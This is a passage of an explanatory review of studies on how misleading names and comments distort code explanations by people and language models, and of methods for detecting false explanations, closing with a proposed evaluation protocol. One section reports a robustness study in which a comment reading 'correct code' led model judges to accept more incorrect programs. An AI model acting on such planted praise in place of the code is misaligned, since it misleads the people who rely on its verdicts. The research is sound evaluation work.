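| Original variable names | 40.5 | 34.2 | 40.5 | 63.8 | 45.0 |
| Placeholders | 38.7 | 26.7 | 44.0 | 64.2 | 44.0 |
| Misleading names | 38.0 | 26.3 | 55.6 | 51.8 | 34.2 |
| Altered control flow | 34.2 | 31.4 | 40.0 | 57.0 | 37.6 |
| Placeholders and altered control flow | 31.1 | 23.1 | 37.5 | 56.2 | 33.0 |

Placeholder names hardly affected the two models, but misleading names lowered their scores by 12 and 11 points. The students' scores fell by only 2.4 points with misleading names, and they did worst when the control flow changed. Each figure for the models combines 500 runs across 21 different prompts, some of which deliberately hampered the model. The runs cover only 20 functions, so a few unusual ones could account for much of a difference in scores.

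The student figures are less precise. Each version had about 120 answers, so 2.4 points is about three answers. Even the largest gap, 9.4 points, would arise by chance about one time in eight if every answer were independent.

The test was also poorly suited to catching students who believed a false name. Even in the "original" version, the researchers had replaced the function's name with `myFunct`, which removed the most informative word. The false names also rarely suggested a particular wrong answer. For example, one function adds up the three previous numbers in a sequence and returns 927 for an input of 14. Its misleading name was `smoothArea`, which doesn't suggest any number. Of twelve answers to the original and misleading versions of this function, one was right. Most of the others were small Fibonacci numbers or guesses close to 14, so these students probably hadn't done the calculation.

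The effect on response times was clearer. Students took about 140 seconds on average with the original version and about a minute longer with the obfuscated one. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a switch from recognising familiar patterns to tracing the code step by step. If so, bad names may mainly slow people down, at least when they know they have to produce an exact answer, which a reviewer skimming a long change does not.

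The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original ones, and no model showed a similar rise. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* takes this as evidence that experts rely more on code structure than on names. That seems too strong, because the "experts" were also undergraduates, presumably those with at least a year's experience in the language. Their percentages correspond to 15 correct answers out of 27 with misleading names and 17 out of 42 with the original ones, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five. If they had ignored the names, their accuracy should also have stayed about the same rather than risen.

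The researchers also tested whether people and models found the same questions hard. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the questions in the same order of difficulty and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four reasoning models and at most 0.10 for the other three.

The resemblance is real but moderate, and it could arise even if the models don't think like students. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation although it answered only 3% to 6% of the questions correctly. Some questions are easier for anyone, since a guesser has an even chance when a function returns `True` or `False` but almost none when it returns 927. Two readers can also fail the same question for different reasons, one by trusting a name and the other by making an arithmetic mistake. The correlations are based only on whether answers were right, so they can't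 distinguish these cases. Comparing the wrong answers would be more informative.

The paper describes confident misreading of false names as a human failure and tests whether models share it, but the student experiment recorded accuracy, time and experience, not confidence. For the models, the researchers used a separate set of 50 programs and estimated confidence from the probabilities the models gave to their own words. Compared with placeholders, misleading names raised confidence in wrong answers on 24 programs and lowered it on 26. Confident errors were most common, at 10% (8 of 80 answers), when the new names were far in meaning from the old ones and the model was also unusually unsure at the names themselves.

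### Names that a decompiler suggests

A decompiler can't recover most of the original names from a compiled program, so some tools use machine learning to suggest new ones. In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025) tested whether these suggestions help. They recruited 40 people with reverse engineering experience, 30 of them students, and showed each person four decompiled functions. For each function, they randomly assigned the person to see either the plain output or a version with names and types from a tool called DIRTY.

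The participants answered questions such as what value a variable would have at a given line. The suggested names and types made no significant difference to their performance, but the participants preferred the code that had them. The usual measures of a tool's quality, which compare its names with the originals, also didn't predict how well people understood the code.

Some of the suggestions were poor. In one function, `index` replaced the original name `klen`, although the variable held a key's length, not a position in a list. The preference for the annotated version is therefore a little worrying, because people can like such a version without understanding the code any better, but it doesn't show that false names fooled them. An average over good and bad suggestions could hide that some helped and others harmed, and finding out would require a separate comparison for the wrong names.

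### Reverse engineering with a model's help

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied a longer task. Its 48 participants, half self-described novices and half self-described experts, each analysed two compiled programs of more than 400 lines: a server with its own communication protocol and an encrypted file manager. Participants had to explain in writing how someone could access a protected file. They could read the code in a decompiler but not run it.

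Each participant could use a language model for one of the programs, chosen at random. The model could summarise a function, rename it or its variables, identify a known algorithm, look for security flaws, document library functions or answer free-form questions. The available models included GPT-4o, the default, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8, and Basque and colleagues divided the score by the minutes spent to get an "understanding rate".

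With the model, the novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute (a 98.55% increase, according to the paper) and was no longer significantly different from the experts' rate. The experts improved little with the model, and their improvement wasn't significant.

The size of the novices' gain is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives their average rate without the model as 0.06, which would make the improvement much smaller. The lower figure fits the other results better, since novices working alone scored 3.12 on average and novices spent about 70 minutes on a program, which gives roughly 0.045 points per minute. A rate can also rise because people finish sooner, even if they understand no more. With 24 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that assisted novices matched the experts.

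Of the 48 explanations written with a model's help, 10 contained a false claim about the program, the same number as among the 48 written without it. But three participants described a buffer overflow that didn't exist, and in each case the model had suggested it. (A buffer overflow is a flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.) Nobody working alone invented a comparable flaw.

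The study shows how such a suggestion affected participants, whereas a benchmark would only record a wrong answer. The three participants spent more than three times the average time on the functions in question and still included the false claim in their conclusions. Across the whole study, people who used the flaw-finding feature more tended to score lower. That could be because its answers misled them, or because people who were already stuck were more likely to try it.

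Other participants did catch errors. One expert said the model had flagged a memory error that wasn't there. But the study doesn't report how many false claims the model made in response to the 34 requests to look for flaws, or how many of those claims participants rejected, so we can't tell how often people catch such errors.

For functions that implement standard algorithms, 85% of the model's names were correct, compared with 66% of people's. The paper calls this difference significant but prints a p-value of 0.4, which is probably a misprint. For functions specific to these programs, 57% of the model's names and 65% of people's were correct. Here too, the paper doesn't report how often someone kept one of the model's wrong names and drew a false conclusion from it.

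Basque and colleagues report that participants who created more names, types and comments themselves understood the programs better, while the number the model created made no detectable difference. They suggest that choosing a name forces an analyst to commit to an idea of what a function does, and that accepting a ready-made name skips this step. Their data can't rule out the reverse, that people are more likely to name a function they already understand. In the most common helpful sequence, a participant asked the model for a summary and then renamed the function by hand, which fits either explanation.

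These results come from particular models, prompts and programs. The programs were not obfuscated, and newer models have replaced the ones in the study. A newer model might invent fewer flaws, but its users might also check its output less. One expert in the study said they were less careful when the model helped them and sometimes missed important details as a result.

### Measuring whether a reader notices

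Experiments that give people a known false explanation in a classroom or a code review seem to be rare. The closest evidence is about programming with an assistant in general. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers work on their own projects for an hour each and recorded 2,013 actions. The developers later undid, redid or discarded 29.4% of the actions that involved a language model. People also discard correct code when they change their minds or find a neater solution, so the figure doesn't measure how many false statements the developers noticed or how many they never questioned.

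In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could show programmers the earlier `average` function, renamed `func0`, with the true explanation, the false explanation "returns the largest value", or no explanation, and ask what it returns for [-3, -1]. Programmers who rely on the false explanation will answer -1, and those who check the loop will answer 0. If more people answer -1 with the false explanation than with none, the explanation caused the extra errors. The group with no explanation is essential because some people will misread the loop on their own.

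The same design would work for a line that reads `config.attraction` beside the comment "pushes nodes apart". Participants could say which way a point moves when its neighbour is close, with only half of them seeing the comment. Estimating an error rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 participants per group, roughly twice as many as Basque and colleagues had in total. But each person would need only a few minutes, compared with more than two hours for the two programs in *Decompiling the Synergy*.

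## How well the measures detect false explanations

Showing every explanation to a hundred programmers would take too long, so researchers usually rely on an automatic score or another model's judgement. These measures also need testing. The earlier `average` function, for example, returns the largest value in a list, or 0 if none is positive. A good measure would give a low score to the explanation "returns the largest value", which is plausible but wrong when every number in the list is negative.

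### Shared words

ROUGE-L, the score behind Face/Off's summary results, finds the longest series of words that a description and its reference contain in the same order, with or without other words in between. If the series has L words, the description d words and the reference r words, the score out of 100 is:

ROUGE-L = 100 · 2L / (d + r)

Suppose the reference is "returns the largest value, or 0 if none is positive", which has 10 words. Four invented descriptions would score as follows:

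| Description | True? | Shared words | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "returns the smallest value, or 0 if none is positive" | No | 9 | 90 |
| "returns the largest value" | No | 4 | 57 |
| "returns the average" | No | 2 | 31 |
| "gives the maximum of zero and every list element" | Yes | 1 | 11 |

The only true description ranks last because its wording differs from the reference. Adding more references would raise its score, but the false description that says "smallest" would still lose only one matching word in ten for that error.

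Shen and colleagues found a similar weakness in real summaries. They shuffled the tokens in each piece of code and asked GPT-3.5-turbo to summarise it in one sentence.

| Code | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Intact, original names | 18.75 |
| A quarter of the tokens shuffled | 17.97 |
| Half of the tokens shuffled | 17.80 |
| All tokens shuffled | 15.04 |
| Intact, anonymous names | 14.97 |

Fully shuffled code isn't a working program, but it still contains all the original words, so a model can guess from `open`, `file` and `json` that the program reads a JSON file. The anonymous version is a working program without most of its descriptive words. Summaries of the two versions get almost the same ROUGE-L score, so ROUGE-L can't distinguish a summary based on what the program does from one based on its vocabulary.

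The one-sentence task contributes to this because a single sentence has room for little beyond the topic, so a good guess at the topic earns most of the available credit. That credit is small, since even the summaries of intact code scored only 18.75 out of 100. Shen and colleagues suggest that the one-sentence prompt may have amplified the effect, and they saw nothing comparable when they tried shuffling on other tasks. They didn't report whether the summaries of shuffled code were true, so the experiment is better evidence about the score than about how the model reads code.

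### Similar meanings

Embedding measures are meant to handle differences in wording. They turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare the lists, as part of the score for rebuilt binary code does. Texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings, so an explanation that says "maximum" should match one that says "largest". But "returns the largest value" and "returns the smallest value" are about the same subject, so their embeddings may also be too similar to tell them apart.

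Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, tested such measures on 540 comments that they had checked by hand. Three models each wrote one comment for each of 180 Java methods. The researchers counted a comment as inaccurate if any statement in it was false about the code's behaviour or intent. About a fifth of GPT-4's comments were inaccurate, a third of GPT-3.5-turbo's and at least half of those from StarCoder, an open model.

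The researchers then checked whether a comment's score was related to its accuracy, using the 141 GPT-3.5-turbo comments they could label with confidence. They found no significant relationship for BLEU, for SentenceBERT (which compares the comment with a human-written one) or for two embedding models that compare the comment with the code. One of those two models, CodeBERT, seemed promising on GPT-3.5-turbo's comments, but it tended to give StarCoder's inaccurate comments higher scores than the accurate ones. A sample of 141 could miss a weak relationship, but a weak relationship wouldn't help much in catching false comments.

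*ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026) compared measures on a larger set of summaries, covering 1,825 Python and 230 Java functions. The table shows how closely each measure's scores correlated with human-checked labels of factual consistency. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Measure | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| BERTScore (embeddings) | 0.02 | 0.19 |
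| SentenceBERT (embeddings) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Model judge | 0.42 | 0.39 |

For Python, the overlap and embedding scores barely correlated with the summaries' factual accuracy. The model judge's scores correlated much more strongly, though still not closely. ChatGPT wrote the summaries and was told to include at least one false sentence in each. The correlations therefore show how well a measure ranks summaries by how wrong they are, but we can't tell from them how often it would mistake a false summary for a true one.

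### Models as judges

A model judge reads the code and the explanation and decides whether they match. It needs no reference explanation and can recognise a correct explanation in unfamiliar words. But it has to understand the code, so whatever misled the model that wrote the explanation can also mislead the judge.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested judges on the closely related task of deciding whether a program does what a problem description asks. They chose 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. The incorrect solutions ran but gave wrong answers. After deleting the original comments, they made six kinds of change that shouldn't affect the verdict and compared the judges' accuracy before and after.

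These are GPT-4o's results on the Python programs:

| Change | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| A comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| A comment suggesting an expert author | 84.6% | 60.8% |
| A comment suggesting a beginner | 79.6% | 71.0% |
| False comments about the task | 60.5% | 82.5% |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 87.3% | 55.4% |
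| An added function that is never called | 77.7% | 67.2% |

GPT-4o accepted 37% of the incorrect programs when they were unchanged and 49% when a comment included two words of praise. All six judges, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two sizes of Llama 3.1, were vulnerable, and the larger models weren't consistently more resistant. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer judges may do better.

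False comments caused GPT-4o's largest drop, reducing its acceptance of correct Java programs by 26.7 points, from 86.5% to 59.8%. But it also rejected more of the incorrect Java programs, 78.5% instead of 63.3%. Averaged over both kinds of program, its accuracy fell by less than 6 points. The comments mainly made GPT-4o more likely to reject programs of both kinds, and did less to weaken its ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones.

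In Moon and colleagues' experiment, the false comment contradicted the description the judge was checking, so it pushed the judge toward rejection. A misled model's false explanation agrees with the false comment or name, so the same influence should push the judge toward acceptance, which is worse. Shen and colleagues' matching test offers some evidence of this. Llama 3 70B rejected every wrong description when the code had its original names, but only 82% when the names were misleading. The researchers think the misleading names made some wrong descriptions seem to fit.

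One precaution is to show the judge a version of the code with placeholder names. In Face/Off, most models chose between two descriptions almost as well with placeholders as with the original names. The names in the explanation need replacing too, or the judge will still see `average` there. The placeholders should also be short, because Moon and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient as random names grew longer, starting from only two characters.

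Grading instructions can also let false explanations pass. One judge prompt in *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025) allows a summary to use comments from the source code, so a summary that repeats a false comment could pass. The prompt also gives the lowest score both to an incorrect summary and to one that fails to capture the code's information, so the score doesn't show which fault the summary has.

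Moon and colleagues told the judge to write test cases before giving its verdict. For Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, this reduced the effect of false comments on correct programs from 10.8 points to 3.3. But a comment reading "correct code" still lowered the rejection rate for incorrect programs by 6.7 points, compared with 11.7 without the instruction. Average accuracy on unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. Writing tests helps a judge only if it gets the test results right, and running the code is the reliable way to get them.

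Models may also be unreliable judges of their own explanations. Khatib and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models may favour their own summaries. Even without this bias, a model that misread a loop when writing an explanation may misread it again when grading. In Kang and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5-turbo's assessment of its own comments had no significant relationship with their accuracy, whether or not it reasoned step by step first.

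When a model grades its own summaries, any bias can distort some comparisons more than others. Le and colleagues had GPT-4o grade summaries from several models, including itself. If it scored each of its own summaries five points too high, the gap between its scores on original and renamed code wouldn't change, but its scores would be inflated relative to DeepSeek V3's. Misreadings shared by the grader and the summarizer wouldn't cancel out in the same way, because misleading names could cause more of them in one version of the code than in the other.

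### Checking an explanation piece by piece

A judge that gives one verdict on a long summary can easily overlook a false sentence in the middle. Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024), in *ETF*, instead check each code element that a summary mentions. They call these elements entities. The method has five steps:

1. A parser lists the classes, methods, variables and other entities in the code.
2. A language model lists the entities that the summary mentions.
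3. A program matches the two lists by their text. An entity that appears only in the summary counts as unsupported.
4. For each matched entity, a language model reads the code and the sentences that mention the entity, then labels the description correct, incorrect or irrelevant.
5. The summary counts as false if at least one entity fails.

One method in the data, `getJobID`, takes a job name and returns -1. A model's summary said that it connects to a database and retrieves the job's ID. The database in the summary matches nothing in the code. The job's ID does have a match, so the false claim that the method retrieves it must be caught in the next step, where a model reads the sentence.

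To test the method, Maharaj and colleagues collected 411 summaries of unaltered Java code from seven models, and Java experts checked 9,933 descriptions of individual entities. Only 303 of these descriptions (3%) were incorrect, but 130 of the summaries contained at least one. The researchers attributed 13.2% of the errors to names and 52.1% to complex code. Comments also caused some errors. In one case, Llama 3 70B described a Java method as expecting text such as `name=value;` because of a commented-out line, but the line that ran looked for something else.

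With GPT-4o doing the checking, the method got an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.28 when GPT-4o judged the whole summary directly. The difference is less impressive than it looks, because a better prompt for direct judging might have closed much of the gap. F1 here is an average over true and false summaries. A judge that called every summary false would score 0.24, and one that called every summary true would score 0.41. GPT-4o must therefore have called nearly every summary false when judging directly, perhaps because the prompt asked it to list the wrongly described entities and gave it no way to answer "none".

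The figures for entity tracing are consistent with missing about a quarter of the false summaries and wrongly flagging about a quarter of the others. Some false alarms occur because a summary adds accurate details in words that don't appear in the code. The method can miss a false summary that changes the form of a name, such as "prepared statement" for `PreparedStatement`, because it may not recognise the name as an entity. When the code called a function or library whose definition the checking models couldn't see, they often guessed its purpose from its name and accepted a wrong description, which is the same mistake they were supposed to detect.

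Entity tracing wouldn't help much with `average`. The summary "Returns the largest value in `values`" mentions one entity, which is in the code, so detecting an error would depend on the model that checks the sentence. Entity tracing couldn't be applied to a summary that mentions no entities.

Bae and colleagues' 2026 method instead checks whole sentences of the summary. A model checks each one for four kinds of error: a wrong name, a wrong type, wrong behaviour, and irrelevant or unsupported content. The model also receives the definitions of functions, classes and variables that the code uses from elsewhere in the project, so it doesn't have to infer what they do from their names. The score is the share of checks that the summary passes.

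The method's correlation with the checked labels was 0.50 for Python and 0.52 for Java, the highest of the methods compared. Without the extra definitions, the correlations fell to 0.43 and 0.47, and the Python figure was hardly better than an ordinary judge's. The test also favored the method, because ChatGPT had planted errors of the kinds the method looks for.

Averaging the checks can also hide a false sentence. A four-sentence summary with one sentence that misstates the code's behaviour passes 15 of 16 checks and scores 0.94, yet that sentence could be the only one a programmer acts on. The individual checks are therefore a better way to catch false explanations than the average.

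### Turning an explanation into tests

A false claim about behaviour usually implies a wrong result for some input. Kang and colleagues use this in a method they call document testing:

1. A language model receives the comment and the method's signature, meaning its name and inputs, but not the code inside it.
2. It turns the comment into testable statements, such as "when the column key is not recognised, the method returns null".
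3. It writes three tests for each statement. For this step it also sees how to create the necessary objects, and existing tests as examples.
4. A program adds the tests to the project and runs them, leaving out any that don't compile.
5. The comment's score is the number of tests that pass, minus a weight times the number that fail.

The score comes from Bayes' rule. If 80% of the tests pass when a comment is accurate and 60% pass when it isn't, each pass multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. So one failure would outweigh two passes. In practice, the researchers got the best results when a failure counted for more than ten passes, probably because a comment with one false statement can still produce many passing tests. They used a weight of 100.

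The detection method succeeded on the statement about the column key. The comment said that the code returns null for an unknown key, but the test failed because the code stops with an error. From the failed test, a developer learns which sentence is wrong and gets an example that proves it.

The method was better than chance but far from reliable. Given one accurate and one inaccurate comment picked at random, it scores the accurate one higher about 67% of the time. One reported cut-off removes 46% of the inaccurate comments and keeps 72% of the accurate ones. Suppose 100 of 300 comments are inaccurate. The filter would remove 46 of those and 56 accurate ones, which lowers the share of inaccurate comments from 33% to 27% (54 of the remaining 198).

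These figures leave out comments that were wrong about intent or referred to something nonexistent, errors that the detection method isn't designed to catch. For example, one comment by the model described a method as accepting every compression format in a list, but the programmer's own comment said that only some were supported. The model couldn't have inferred this from the code.

Some false alarms had nothing to do with the comment, such as a test that failed because it tried to open a file that didn't exist. Another false alarm came from a comment that said only that a method was "deprecated", meaning that programmers should stop using it. The model wrote a test that expected the method to do nothing, and the test failed because the method still worked.

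The signature could also cause errors because it includes the method's name. A model given the description "goes through the list and returns a number" and the name `average` might write tests that expect a mean. If the method computes something else, the tests would fail and a true but vague description would look false. Replacing the name with `func0` would prevent this, as long as the test code uses the same placeholder.

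### Rebuilding the code from its explanation

Khatib and colleagues decided against testing summaries by rebuilding the code from them, but other researchers have developed this method. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) had a model describe a piece of code in at most 128 characters. They then replaced the code with that description, asked the same model to write the missing code, and ran the project's tests.

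The new code may pass even if the description is useless, because the surrounding code makes the answer obvious. The researchers therefore repeat the test with the instruction "TODO: Implement." in place of the description. They call the difference in pass rates the lift. These are some of their results on the short functions of HumanEval, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Model | Pass rate with description | Lift | Pass rate without description |
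|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 40.2% | 30.4 | 9.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 34.8% | 19.6 | 15.2% |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 18.9% | 3.7 | 15.2% |
| PaLM 2-S | 8.3% | -0.2 | 8.5% |

Most of Gemini Nano 2's successes would have happened without its descriptions, so anyone who looked only at the 18.9% would overestimate how much the descriptions helped.

A failure doesn't prove that a description was false, either. DeepSeek-Coder solved 75.6% of the same problems from the original instructions, which included sample results, but only 40.2% from its own descriptions. Some of those descriptions may have been true but too short to rebuild the function from. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) uses the procedure to produce altered programs on purpose, because going from code to a general description and back often changes something. Any of those changes could make a true description look false.

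A false explanation can also pass. Suppose the explanation of `average` is "returns the largest value", and the second model writes the usual loop but happens to start the running maximum at 0. The new program then behaves like the original, so the false explanation passes. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a similar risk when models translate ordinary language into formal logic and back: two formal versions can agree although neither matches the original text. Using a different model to write the new program makes shared mistakes less likely. A description that simply recites the code will also pass, although it may tell the reader nothing about the code's purpose.

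Dristi and Dwyer (2026) apply the idea to individual summaries in *SONAR*. Their system automatically generates many test inputs, runs the original and the rebuilt function on each, and reports the share of inputs on which the results match. They found 90% agreement with labelled examples, but this figure combines correctness with how abstract, concise and fluent the summaries were, so it doesn't measure the share of false summaries the system catches.

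The model that rebuilds the function is given the function's original name and parameter names, so a summary may get credit for information that came from the names. False names may also lead the model to write an incorrect program from a true summary. *Clover* (2023), which checks whether code, documentation and formal specifications agree, avoids part of this problem by hiding the function's name when GPT-4 rebuilds code from a specification.

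Reporting a share of matching inputs also makes rare errors look unimportant. If the test inputs are lists of five numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, all five are negative in one list out of 32. A program that returns the largest value would therefore match `average` on about 97% of the inputs, and a reader might take that to mean the explanation is almost certainly right.

### Choosing inputs that expose the error

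A few carefully chosen inputs can be more useful than thousands of random ones. Adding the empty list to the earlier comparison of three explanations of `average` gives each explanation a score:

| Explanation | [2, 4, 9] | [-3, -1] | Empty list | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "returns the average" | 5 | -2 | No value | 0 of 3 |
| "returns the largest value" | 9 | -1 | No value | 1 of 3 |
| "returns the largest value, or 0 if none is positive" | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
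| *What the function returns* | 9 | 0 | 0 | |

If the lists contained only positive numbers, such as [2, 4, 9], [5, 1] and [3, 8], the explanation "returns the largest value" would get full marks. If a list's only item were a positive number, even "returns the average" would get credit, because the average of [7] is 7.

The score of 1 out of 3 depends on which lists we picked, and other lists could give anything from 0 to 3, so it doesn't mean that the explanation is one-third true. A single counterexample, such as [-3, -1], makes the explanation false whatever the score.

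In experiments with misleading names or comments, researchers can choose inputs for which the code's actual output differs from what the names or comments suggest. They should also include empty inputs, negative numbers and values just above and below any limit in the code, since an explanation can be wrong in ways the researchers didn't plan. If the code has been mutated, at least one input should give a different result before and after the edit.

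### A protocol for testing explanations

A sound experiment would use programs whose behavior can be determined from the visible code alone. Each program would have three versions: one with its original names, one with anonymous names, and one with misleading names that suggest a specific false description. The model would explain each version several times, in separate sessions with the same prompt. An experiment on comments would also need true comments and irrelevant comments as controls, which CodeCrash lacked.

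Next, someone divides each explanation into separate claims so that each can be checked on its own. For example, "Returns the largest value and ignores empty lists" makes two claims about behaviour. "Used to find the highest account balance" is a claim about purpose. If the code can't confirm or refute a claim like this, the graders should mark it as unverifiable rather than false.

For each claim about behaviour, the researchers write down what it implies for the chosen inputs, then run the code. A person should check every mismatch before counting it as an error, because a missing file can make a test fail even when the explanation is correct. If the code can't run on its own, two people can separately check the claim against it, and the researchers can report how often the two agreed.

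Each explanation then goes into one of four categories, shown here with answers about `average`:

| Answer | Category |
|---|---|
| "Returns the largest value, or 0 if none is positive" | Correct |
| "Returns the largest value" | False |
| "Goes through a list and returns a number" | Incomplete |
| "I can't tell what this function does" | Withheld |

An explanation is false if it makes even one false claim about the code's behaviour. To count incomplete answers fairly, the researchers have to decide before the experiment what an adequate explanation must mention.

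Withheld answers need their own category because they can make a model look better or worse than it is. Suppose one model explains all 100 programs and gets 10 wrong, while another explains only 40 and gets 6 wrong. The second model gives fewer false explanations, but 15% of its explanations are false, compared with 10% of the first model's. Reporting both the number and the rate of false explanations lets readers decide which matters more.

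The graders shouldn't know which model wrote an explanation or which names were in the code it was given. They can work from the anonymous code, with the same placeholders replacing the names in the explanation. This keeps the false name from influencing them, although a remark like "despite its name" can still reveal which version the model was given. The same precaution applies to a model judge, which also shouldn't be the model that wrote the explanations.

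When the model rebuilds a program, its names and comments need separate scores. A script can ignore the comments and count the false names, with separate counts for recovered properties and new variables. Graders can judge the comments as claims. A line that keeps `config.attraction` but adds the comment "pushes nodes apart" would count as one false name and one true comment.

The annotators who worked with Maharaj and colleagues initially needed half an hour or more per summary. At that rate, two people grading one explanation of each version of 100 programs would need about 300 hours. An automatic measure could do the first pass, but people would also have to read a random sample of the explanations it accepted to check for false ones it missed. The researchers should also include some explanations they already know to be true or false, such as the false explanation "returns the largest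 value" for `average`, and report how many of each kind the measure got wrong.
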